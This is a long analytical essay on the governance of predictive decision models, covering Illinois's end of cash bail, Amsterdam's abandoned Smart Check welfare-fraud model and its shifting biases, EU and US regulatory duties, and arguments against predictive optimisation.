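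Illinois's Pretrial Fairness Act (PFA) abolished money bail on 18 September 2023 (Griffin 2024, *The PFA at One Year*). It also requires the state to prove that nothing less restrictive than jail would deal with the danger or the risk of flight. The court must therefore consider the alternatives to detention in each case, which a comparison of error rates does not require.

Olson, Stemen and colleagues report in *Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA* that in the first year after cash bail ended, average jail populations fell by 14% in Cook and other urban counties and by 25% in rural ones. The rate of missed hearings did not change, according to Hancock (2024) in *A year after end of cash bail*. Olson told Capitol News Illinois that courts were probably releasing about the same share of people as before, but that defendants now got out within a day or two without paying, when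 previously they had needed a few days to find the money. A study that coded each case only as released or detained would record little change, even though people were spending less time in jail and keeping their money.

By July 2025, the decline had partly reversed. The state's jail population was still lower than before the law, but it was higher in Cook County and a few other large counties. Arrests and local policies may explain part of this, and people who work in the courts told the researchers that judges were jailing more people for breaking the conditions of their release.

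### Cost, authority and the spread of supervision

A court with a fixed budget can't offer every defendant a ride, a counsellor and help with child care. Even a cheap service needs staff and working phone numbers. These limits are a good reason to test an option before adopting it, as the Seattle trial shows, but they don't justify leaving it out of the comparison. Jail also costs money, and every alternative will look expensive if the court treats its jail places as already paid for.

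A contractor who builds a risk model usually has no authority to create new services, and judges may not either. Before Illinois began providing state-funded supervision in 2023, most judges outside the larger counties could only release a defendant or require bond. Politicians can also push to restore options that a state has removed. In August 2025, the White House ordered a review of federal funding for states that had ended cash bail, according to the Center for Criminal Justice's *Loyola's 15 Minutes of Fame*.

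This limits what a developer can fairly be blamed for, but a developer can still report how a detention rule compares with release plus reminders, or state that there is no evidence on the alternative. Someone other than the court may also provide the missing option. In Santa Clara County, the public defender's office sent the reminders, using phone numbers it already had.

The more troubling objection is that courts may use a new, milder option on people whom they would otherwise have released without conditions. New York City's experience with supervised release was encouraging. Melanie Skemer, who studied the programme, said in Arnold Ventures' *As Pretrial Reform Builds National Momentum* that judges used it to release people who might otherwise have faced money bail or jail. She found no increase in new arrests over nine months, and people in the programme were no more likely than other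 defendants to have a warrant for missing court.

In Illinois, supervision grew by more than the jail population fell. Olson and colleagues found that the total number of people in jail or under pretrial supervision had risen 17% two years after the law took effect. In rural counties, the number under supervision rose 138% between July 2023 and July 2025. They attribute much of this growth to the new state service, which gave every judge in Illinois the option of supervision, rather than to the end of money bail itself.

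Whether this is a good exchange depends on whom the courts supervise and how. A monthly phone call is far less harmful than jail, but an ankle monitor is a serious burden on someone who would have come to court without one. Supervision can also lead to jail. In Illinois, a defendant whose original charge did not allow detention may still be detained after breaking a condition of release, if both the charge and the violation are serious enough.

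Suppose a court used to jail 20 of every 100 defendants and release the other 80 without conditions. After it gains the option of supervision, it jails 10, supervises 40 and releases 50 without conditions. Ten people avoid jail, but 30 who would previously have been released without conditions must now report to an officer or wear a monitor. If an auditor's data still have only two categories, released and detained, the release rate will rise from 80% to 90%, and those 30 people will count as released both before and after.

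## How did the three choices work out in Amsterdam's welfare model?

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out the welfare applications that deserved an investigation. The city chose the model's goal, population and available decisions, then tried it on real applicants. It gave the code and documents to investigative journalists, and later ran their tests on data that privacy law barred it from sharing. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the results. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) adds interviews with people who built the model and people who opposed it.

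The city had reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles for childcare benefits, and over six years officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam itself had used a cruder "Fraud Scorecard", which counted parenthood, gender and neighbourhood as risk factors.

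### Fewer investigations, more rejections

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit the person's home unannounced. Payments may be late during an investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures that Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, gave the journalists.

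Smart Check was supposed to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and reject a larger share of those it investigated. It also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to do better than its caseworkers.

A concern about debt motivated these aims, since people who receive too much welfare have to pay it back. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the city cared more about keeping vulnerable people out of debt than about catching as many fraudsters as possible. One internal document projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

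The two headline measures can improve while the debt problem gets worse. Suppose the city investigates 70 of every 1,000 applicants and rejects 20 of those 70, or 29%. With a new model it investigates 30 and rejects 15, or 50%. It has met both targets, but five more people receive money that they may have to repay. An investigation that prevents a debt by correcting a form would also count against the rejection target.

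The target variable was whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label staff had given to past cases. The city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation. A model could therefore predict the label well and still repeat the caseworkers' mistakes.

### Every applicant, judged by the records of suspects

The affected population was everyone in the city who applied for welfare. The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, so it learned only from people someone had already chosen to investigate. Staff had labelled more than half of these cases investigation-worthy, while caseworkers normally flagged only around 7% of people.

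A model trained on such a mixture will tend to give ordinary applicants scores that are too high. Suppose that exactly half of the training cases deserve an investigation but only 7% of all applications do, and that the model's features separate the two kinds of case equally well in both sets. Then

real odds = odds implied by the score × (0.07 / 0.93)

The city flagged applications that scored above 0.56. That score implies odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27. Adjusting for the 7% of applications that caseworkers flagged lowers the odds to about 0.096, a probability of about 9%, so roughly nine in ten applicants just above the threshold would have nothing worth investigating. This is only a guide, because nobody measured how many applications deserved to be flagged.

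The score used 15 features, including whether the person had received benefits before, the value of their assets and how many addresses they had on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up the separate contributions of its features, so that staff could see what had raised a score. An applicant could learn how much their addresses had counted, but that would not settle whether the city should hold frequent moves against someone who needs welfare.

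### Investigate, or process as usual

According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry for Smart Check in the public Algorithm Register of government algorithms, an enforcement officer first checked whether a flag was justified. A second officer then investigated, and an employee of another department made the final decision, so a flag did not by itself lead to a rejection. Ordinary benefits staff handled unflagged applications and could still refer them to enforcement.

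Smart Check's score could be used either to send an applicant to enforcement or to leave the application with the benefits staff. Investigators could ask an applicant to correct paperwork, but this was a possible result of an investigation, not an alternative to one. The register entry lists incomplete or ambiguous information among the reasons for involving enforcement, so someone who forgot a document could end up with the same department as someone hiding income.

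The published accounts describe no trial in which the city offered flagged applicants help with their forms before investigating them. Such a trial would have suited the aim of preventing debt. If phone calls could fix 30 of 70 flagged applications, the city would have 40 left to investigate, with the same model and threshold. A call would not expose someone determined to conceal money, so the city would have needed to measure how many cases the calls resolved and how many they missed.

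### Which mistakes should be equal?

The city chose to equalise the share of all people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that a needless investigation is a burden that groups should bear equally. It decided against comparing how often each group's flags were wrong because it thought that measure was too concerned with the model's efficiency.

Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model.

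| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's criterion) | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

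Under the model, non-Dutch applicants fared worse than Dutch applicants on three of the four measures. The exception was the share of flags that were mistaken, which was higher for Dutch applicants.

Even the measures that agree on the direction would require different corrections. If p is the share of a group whose applications deserve an investigation, then

share of group wrongly flagged = (1 − p) × false positive rate

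The figures in the table imply that p was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had met its criterion by reducing the non-Dutch share to 13.7%, the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, a non-Dutch person would have been about 30% more likely to face suspicion than a Dutch person.

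These values of p are far higher than a city would expect among ordinary applications. When few people in any group deserve an investigation, the two measures are almost equal. For example, if p is 5% in one group and 10% in another, wrongly flagging 5% of each group gives false positive rates of 5.3% and 5.6%.

The city's criterion was also easier to calculate, because investigators only had to check the flagged applications, whereas a false positive rate depends on knowing how many of the unflagged applications were sound. But the criterion gave every wrongful investigation the same weight, whether the applicant had to send in a bank statement or was visited by an inspector.

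### The first test and the correction

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

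The city also tested its caseworkers, which few institutions do before they introduce a model. Unlike the model's mistakes, the caseworkers' mistakes more often affected women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training cases. For example, if 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 45 of 100 Western cases are labelled "investigation-worthy", reweighting can bring both totals to 52.5. Each labelled non-Western case counts as 0.875 of a case and each of the others as about 1.19, which lowers the labelled total from 60 to 52.5. For Western cases, the labelled ones count for more and the others for less, which raises the labelled total from 45 to 52.5. The model is then less likely to link a feature to the label merely because the feature is more common among non-Western applicants. The method works the same way whether the original difference came from prejudiced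 caseworkers or from real errors in the applications.

After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality, and the gap between men and women remained. Full-time parents were already wrongly flagged at a higher rate than other applicants, and that gap grew. A spokesperson later said that the city's bias analysis did not include whether applicants had children.

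The difference in how often flags were wrong also grew. A better model can sometimes narrow several of these gaps at once, though they generally can't all be closed at the same time. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the point a little when it describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed.

### The bias reverses

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences for the applicants. The model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

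Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which is consistent with the mismatch between the training cases and ordinary applications. Raising it could have reduced the number of investigations. A low threshold would not explain why the bias reversed, though, and nobody has established the cause. The weights suited past investigations and may have overcorrected when the city applied the model to all applicants. The mix of applicants may also have changed.

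Chance could account for some of the difference between women and men. Suppose that half of 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, a gap of about 22%. A gap at least this large would appear about one time in seven even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. If it wrongly flagged 240 men and 293 women, the gap would still be about 22%, but one at least that large would appear by chance less than one time in 100.

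The journalists could examine only totals that the city calculated for one characteristic at a time, so they could compare women with men and Dutch with non-Dutch applicants, but could not look separately at non-Dutch women. They also had to trust the city's figures, though they saw no sign that anyone had altered them. When the city reran parts of its analysis, it could not recreate its original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model led to broadly the same conclusions as the published ones, but differed from them by more than rounding could explain.

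Accounts of the pilot differ. Lighthouse Reports dates it to June–August 2023 and the Algorithm Register to April–July. More importantly, Pulitzer Center describes caseworkers reviewing the same applications alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced their screening, so the city couldn't compare the two for bias. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the pilot shows that the model had biases but not that caseworkers would have treated those applicants more equally.

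In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the city council the pilot would end. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

### Did the trial work?

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the city had set out to test whether the model worked, not to introduce it regardless of the results. By that standard, the pilot succeeded. The city published its plans, tested for bias, found a failure that its earlier tests had missed, and stopped before the model had screened many more people. It also learned that its own caseworkers were biased. But de Koning and others on the team did not want to give up on the model, and he suggested another 12 months of testing and refinement.

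The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that advised the city on welfare, had objected to the project before there were any results. Its members included benefit recipients and advocates. City staff presented the plan to them in autumn 2021, and their comments led the city to use fewer variables and exclude age, but they still did not support the project. In March 2022, two months before the first bias results, they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. They called the algorithm "disproportionate" because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

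The city responded to the 3% figure by saying that it was looking for mistakes as well as fraud, and that an honest mistake can also leave someone in debt. Caseworkers were also already screening every applicant, so abandoning the model would not end the screening. But the city's point about mistakes also supports the Participation Council's case, because if many of the people the city hoped to find had made honest mistakes, it needed a reason to send them to enforcement before offering help.

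Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom and an informal adviser to the city, objected for a related reason. He doubted that a city has the right to use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, and lower error rates would not have answered that objection. He also warned that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women in certain postcodes. The city could in principle have tested for this with enough data.

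If the pilot had produced equal errors and fewer investigations, the project team would have had good grounds to continue. The Participation Council and de Zwart could still have opposed the model, because the pilot tested only whether Smart Check met the city's aims, not whether those aims justified scoring every applicant. Groot Wassink explained the decision to stop by pointing to the bias, so the decision did not mean the city had accepted this broader objection.

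Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, was dissatisfied with the decision because the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing process discriminated and said the group had always maintained this. She and other advocates would have preferred the city to work on the rising cost of living, the demands for documents and the distrust that recipients felt.

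### After Smart Check

The city's executive had already begun to reconsider who should approve such models. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), an October letter to the local audit office, the executive rejected a ban on algorithms but agreed to decide for itself whether high-risk ones were fair. It also promised to discuss with the city council how far the city could rule out bias. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, had learned of Smart Check only in the month its pilot was due to start, when it had already been in development for years.

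*Slimme Check* (2024), an article on the city's research platform Openresearch.amsterdam, presented the project as an example of working with a citizen panel and credited the Participation Council with "valuable input". The council's members had changed the design, but they had also asked the city to abandon the project. The city has since replaced the council, for reasons that may be unrelated to Smart Check. It repealed the ordinance that governed the council (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), and the rules for the successor body bar former members from appointment (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). An amendment that October, *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025), reserves at least six of up to 12 seats for welfare clients or their representatives.

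Bodaar said in March 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The register listed Smart Check as out of use that September, but the entry still included the pre-pilot claim that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did. Amsterdam remains one of few cases to learn from. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment system, notes that independent evaluations of public-sector models in use are still comparatively rare. Dutch cities also lack a settled legal standard for judging such models. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) reports that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far statistical measures match the legal test for discrimination.

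De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. This would change the goal, the population and the decision. The national benefits office has used an algorithm since 2022 for a purpose closer to Smart Check's aim of preventing debt. The algorithm finds parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, and the office offers them a personal adviser. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that more than 1,800 parents had accepted help by June 2024, and that the algorithm had identified most of them.

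These parents could still face enforcement after being offered help. In May 2025 the national audit office warned that the benefits office could use what parents told their advisers for other purposes, such as fraud detection. The advisers kept notes, and colleagues who look for benefit abuse could read those notes. In December 2026 the benefits office was still using the algorithm and had not entered it in the public register.

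## Who should make these choices, and when should no model be built?

Amsterdam's officials had largely settled Smart Check's goal, population and available decisions before they showed the plan to the Participation Council. Other people may have had a better claim to make these choices, or at least a claim to hear about them sooner.

### Politicians, developers and the people affected

Elected politicians have the strongest claim to set the goal, because voters can remove them. They also control things that no developer can change, such as which conduct leads to arrest and whether a court can pay for rides. But laws and ballot measures tend to combine several choices. In 2020 Californians rejected Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with risk assessment. Liu and colleagues note that advocacy groups had warned of inaccurate and biased tools. A voter who disliked both cash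 bail and risk scores could not vote against both, so it is hard to tell from the result what Californians wanted judges to do.

Public agencies decide what the law leaves open, and they know how a programme runs from day to day. But many buy their models, and Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that agencies often don't recognise that buying a model hands policy decisions to its developer.

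Developers know what the records can measure. They can warn a court that an arrest is not the same as a crime, or tell a housing agency that it must decide how to weigh illness against years of homelessness. But they are more likely to overlook whatever is hard to turn into a prediction. Wang and colleagues point out that a forecast is more useful for deciding whom to lock up than for deciding how to rehabilitate someone, so an institution that relies on forecasts may stop considering rehabilitation. A company that sells risk scores also has little reason to recommend text messages instead.

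The people affected by a model know about burdens that aren't in the records, such as waiting weeks for a refund or having an inspector visit their home. But they don't all want the same thing. A child-welfare model affects both a parent under suspicion and a child in danger, and only the parent is likely to attend a public meeting. People who attend may also differ from those who can't get time off work.

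Developers know the data, but that gives them no special right to decide what a court or a welfare office is for. It seems better for elected politicians to set the goal publicly, after developers have explained what the data leave out and the people affected have described what the decisions do to them. If officials consult a committee only when the design is nearly finished, it can still get a variable removed, as Amsterdam's did, but it will struggle to change the model's purpose.

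### Can other people guess what benefit recipients want?

The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes three surveys that suggest officials need more than a general opinion survey. More than 3,200 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom chose how the state should process a benefit claim. A human administrator would take longer, for instance eight weeks, while an AI system would be faster but have a 5 to 30% higher risk of wrongly rejecting the claim.

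Many people would accept a small loss of accuracy for a quicker answer, but benefit recipients rejected the AI option significantly more often than others. The researchers also asked some participants to answer as they thought the other group would. People who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust AI, even when the researchers paid British participants for accurate guesses. Recipients were better at judging what non-recipients thought. Telling participants that they could appeal to a human administrator raised trust only slightly.

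The US sample was representative of the population, and about 20% of its members were receiving benefits. In the UK, the researchers aimed for equal numbers of people who did and did not receive Universal Credit, a benefit for low-income households. The difference matters when officials consult the public, because the overall figure from a representative sample can hide recipients' views. Suppose 60% of non-recipients and 40% of recipients would accept the AI system. If 20% of the population receives benefits, 56% of people would accept the system even though most recipients would not.

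The researchers recommend involving vulnerable groups in design. Their results support this, since other people are bad at guessing these groups' attitudes. However, the researchers measured attitudes to hypothetical systems and did not test whether participation improves a real one. They also asked who should process a claim and how fast, but not what the benefits system should try to achieve.

### Writing the choices down

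Outsiders can challenge a choice more easily if they know someone made it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend stating the goals, documenting the model and involving the communities it will affect. Much of the documentation researchers have proposed describes a model that already exists, which limits what a critic can change.

Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, similarly object that a team working through an ethics checklist before release has already assumed that it will release something. They propose open questions about whether a model suits the task at all. The questions are mainly about validity, meaning whether a model predicts what its designers think it predicts.

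The protocol has five parts. The agency describes the task and the decisions that come before and after it, including how people enter the population. It then explains how well the recorded outcomes match what it wants to know, what evidence links the inputs to the outcome, and how the training cases differ from the people the model will score. Finally, it weighs these problems against other considerations, such as efficiency.

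One question is what the agency would want to learn from an oracle that could answer anything about the future. In Coston and colleagues' child-welfare example, the agency would ask whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. No record contains the answer, so the agency has to compare that outcome with the ones it does record.

| Recorded outcome | Reports for which it is known | Main weakness |
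|---|---|---|
| Someone reports the child again, for example within six months | All | At the same level of risk, people are more likely to report poor families and families of colour |
| A court removes the child from home, for example within two years | Those the agency investigated | The agency cannot tell what would have happened in the other cases |

The agency also has to say whether an investigation could have changed the outcome, because help from caseworkers can make a child look safe in the records.

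The developers of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool chose removal from home as the outcome to predict. They defended this choice by showing that the tool's score also identified children at higher risk of going to hospital with an injury. This is useful evidence because hospital visits don't depend on the county's own decisions in the way removals do, but it does not settle whether a county should score families to find these children.

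Validity questions can expose a bad proxy, but an agency with an objectionable goal could answer them all well. Coston and colleagues treat agreement with the collective values of the relevant stakeholders as a separate requirement, though those stakeholders often disagree. They also describe their protocol as a skeleton that still needs comments from the people who would use it.

Some governments already require or recommend a written assessment. Canada made algorithmic impact assessments compulsory for its government agencies in 2019. In its Data Ethics Framework, the British government asks public bodies to identify user needs and unintended consequences, but Coston and colleagues say the framework does not address the problem of proxy outcomes. Several of the same researchers later worked with US public agencies and community groups on *The Situate AI Guidebook* (2024), a set of questions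 for staff to discuss before they commit to an AI project. The questions cover the project's goals and intended use, the law, the data and how the agency would govern the system.

There is little evidence that such documents change decisions by themselves. The clearer examples of changed decisions involve outside criticism. Wang and colleagues report that Oregon withdrew a tool similar to Allegheny's after critics pointed to racial bias in the Allegheny tool. They also describe a rejected proposal to allocate donated kidneys by how many years of life each patient would gain. One reason for the rejection was that patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get a transplant, which weakened the incentive to look after their kidneys. These cases show that people can stop a model, sometimes before anyone uses it, but not how often a well-documented model escapes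 challenge because nobody reads the documents.

### What the EU requires before an organisation uses a model

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require some organisations to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 6* explains that the duty also applies to organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists what the assessment must contain, and these requirements overlap only partly with the choices of goal, population and available decisions.

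| Choice | What the organisation must describe | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | How it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose | Whether the purpose is a good one |
| Population | The groups of people the system is likely to affect, and the risks to them | How those people came to be in the population |
| Decisions | Human oversight, and what it will do if the risks materialise | Whether it could achieve the purpose in another way |

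Article 27 of the EU AI Act would require a city with a model like Smart Check to say how long and how often it will use the system, and to describe the risk of wrongly investigating an applicant. The city would not have to compare investigating the applicant with phoning them about a missing document.

None of this is compulsory yet. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators postponed it that summer. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 27. Public authorities may have until August 2030 to bring existing systems into line, based on Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus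 package*, which describes the amendments as they stood before adoption.

The amendments kept the assessment but let organisations refer to the one they carry out under data protection law. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, warns that this could become a shortcut, with organisations considering data protection and neglecting other fundamental rights. The risk is real, but data protection law does require an organisation to assess whether its use of personal data is necessary and proportionate. A regulator could use that requirement to ask about less intrusive options, which Article 27 does not mention.

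### What remains of the US rules on credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race and sex. Regulation B, which implements the Act, included an "effects test" for disparate impact from 1977 until July 2026. Under this test, a lender could break the law with a neutral-looking practice that disadvantaged one group, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less unequal way.

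If the lender's rule requiring two years at the same address excluded far more Black than white applicants, the lender might have had to explain why it needed the rule and why nothing fairer would do. This test did not require the lender to justify its goal of profit, but it could make the lender consider alternatives.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the effects test and states that ECOA does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The agency argues that the Act lacks the wording about effects found in some other discrimination laws. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows these claims. Supporters of the old test can point to congressional reports from 1975 and 1976, one of which said that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices.

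Lenders still may not discriminate intentionally. The Supreme Court has also recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans but not car loans, so mortgage applicants can still bring such claims. Leung (2026), writing for a compliance business, says that California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York still recognise disparate impact in their own laws.

Federal agencies are unlikely to bring such cases themselves. An executive order in April 2025 told them to avoid using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) says the CFPB had stopped using it in supervision and enforcement before the new rule took effect. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped.

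The CFPB also changed a rule about how people enter the population. Regulation B has prohibited lenders from discouraging applications since 1975, because discrimination can happen before anyone applies. The ban now covers only statements that show an intent to discriminate. Rouzer (2026), writing on behalf of one of the groups fighting the change, says in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the old version had stopped lenders from avoiding Black communities when they opened branches or advertised. For-profit lenders have also lost the option of using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes.

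Courts could still overturn the new rule. Fair-housing groups and two companies sued in May 2026, and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second case in October. The plaintiffs in the first case did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments will run until 12 January 2027, so the rule remains in force in December 2026.

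### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues argue that people should presume one kind of model illegitimate until its developers show otherwise, which goes further than asking for better documentation. They call it predictive optimisation, which means using machine learning to make predictions about the future and then making decisions about individuals based on those predictions.

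This definition covers a college that uses machine learning to predict applicants' first-year grades and selects them on that basis. It excludes a college that admits everyone above a certain test score, because that uses no machine learning. It also excludes a college that trains a model to imitate its admissions officers, because the model copies past judgements. The argument therefore doesn't apply to Smart Check, which learned from labels that staff had given to old cases.

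The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and examined eight that were in use and had serious consequences. These were COMPAS, the Allegheny tool, HireVue for hiring, EAB Navigate for students at risk of dropping out, Upstart for lending, Facebook's suicide prediction, Optum's ImpactPro for medical risk and Velogica for life insurance. They checked each for seven shortcomings.

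| Shortcoming | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student may be likely to leave college because of a planned move, so extra teaching won't help |
| The target differs from the goal | Arrests stand in for crimes |
| The training cases differ from the people scored | In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
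| Individual lives are hard to predict | A model with two inputs did about as well as COMPAS, which had 137 |
| Error rates differ between groups | COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants |
| People cannot contest the result | Defendants cannot correct the information that COMPAS uses about them |
| People adapt to the model | Borrowers open store credit cards to raise their scores |

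A developer could fix some of these problems, but Wang and colleagues argue that the fixes take away the promised low cost and speed that made the model attractive. A bank may have to wait years to see if a borrower repays before it knows whether its lending decision was right. A proper appeal process needs staff who can explain the score and review mistakes.

This is a good argument against the sales pitch, but it is weaker against a court that expects a tool to be slow and expensive and only wants fewer needless detentions. The evidence is also uneven. Of the 56 combinations of system and shortcoming, the researchers found concrete evidence for 22, and 12 of those concern COMPAS and the Allegheny tool. For the other 34 they had only partial evidence, sometimes from a similar system, and all their evidence on Velogica was partial. They blame this partly on companies' secrecy, which is plausible,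 but their claim about every such system still rests heavily on two that researchers have studied closely.

### Who has to prove what

At present, critics usually have to show that a model is harmful. Wang and colleagues want developers and the institutions that use their models to show that it isn't, and provide 27 questions for them to answer before deployment. Developers without satisfactory answers should not be allowed to go ahead.

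In 2017, the health software company Epic released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed that the model would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it 76 to 83% of the time. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model before a 2021 study found that the figure was 63%. Liu and colleagues add that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Under the proposed rule, Epic would have needed to produce such a test before hospitals relied on the model.

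When evidence is inconclusive, what happens depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a county thinks there is a 60% chance that a tool will prevent 20 needless detentions a year and a 40% chance that it will cause 40. On average, the tool would add four needless detentions a year, but nobody can prove that it is harmful. The county can start using it if critics must prove harm, but must run a trial or do without it if the developer must prove benefit.

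The same standard could reasonably apply to the practice that the model would replace, such as screening by Amsterdam's caseworkers. If only new systems have to meet it, an equally bad existing practice can continue by default. Wang and colleagues partly allow for this by accepting that a model may be legitimate if no alternative, including shutting the system down, would avoid its problems without causing other serious harm.

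They also think some models need more justification than others. A travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday needs very little. A model needs more when a government makes the decision, the person has no other provider to turn to, the consequences are severe, or the decision imposes a burden. All four apply to pretrial detention.

For scarce opportunities such as college places, one alternative to a predictive model is a partial lottery, which picks at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. If a college has 100 places and 400 qualified applicants it can't reliably tell apart, each applicant would have a 25% chance. A partial lottery probably wouldn't suit bail, where people in similar situations have a stronger claim to the same treatment.

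### When the problem is not a lack of predictions

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) traces many failures to the way computer scientists simplify a problem. Engineers routinely treat part of a system as a box with inputs and outputs so they can ignore everything else. When they model a court this way, they may require equal error rates inside the box but leave out the judge who reads the score and the police who made the arrest. A tool built for one court may also fail in another where people use it differently. Selbst and colleagues warn of a "solutionism trap", in which a team never considers that the best answer may not involve technology.

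In *Interventions over Predictions*, Barabas and colleagues (2018) object to the purpose of risk assessment in criminal justice, arguing that courts that use machine learning only to forecast crime will find it hard to break cycles that the justice system helps to cause. For example, a person who loses a job while in jail may be more likely to offend later, and the higher risk score then becomes a reason for more jail. Barabas and colleagues would still use statistical models, but they would use machine learning to look for possible causes of crime, test these with causal methods and choose interventions accordingly.

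Sometimes an institution can act without predicting anything. Text reminders are cheap enough for a county to send them to every defendant with a phone, so it would gain almost nothing by building a model to choose who gets one. The case for prediction is stronger when help is scarce or when the action harms people who don't need it, as jail does.

### What would change each side's mind

Defenders of formal models reply that a developer has to name an outcome, which other people can then dispute. Johnson and Zhang point out that officials who write rules such as the voucher priorities rarely test whether those rules work. Organised groups can also win priority for their own members. Wang and colleagues concede that formalising decisions can make discrimination easier to see, and that the investigation of COMPAS helped people understand racism in criminal justice.

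They answer that a model also fixes one idea of fairness and applies it to everyone, whereas people who decide cases can keep arguing about what is fair. This seems too generous to human decision-makers, who may never have that argument. A better reply is the evidence that simple formulas, which staff can work out by hand, are often about as accurate as machine learning. With such a formula, an agency could state its goal and test its rule without a model that few people understand.

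The defence of a model depends on people being able to see its target and change it. If an agency keeps the target secret, as the IRS keeps the details of its audit selection, defenders lose much of their reason to prefer the model. They should also prefer a simple rule if a fair test shows that it does as well as the model. Wang and colleagues accept that a developer may be able to answer their objections. A strong answer would be a randomised trial in which a pretrial tool led to fewer detentions, and no more missed hearings, than when judges had no risk scores but could offer defendants reminders and rides.

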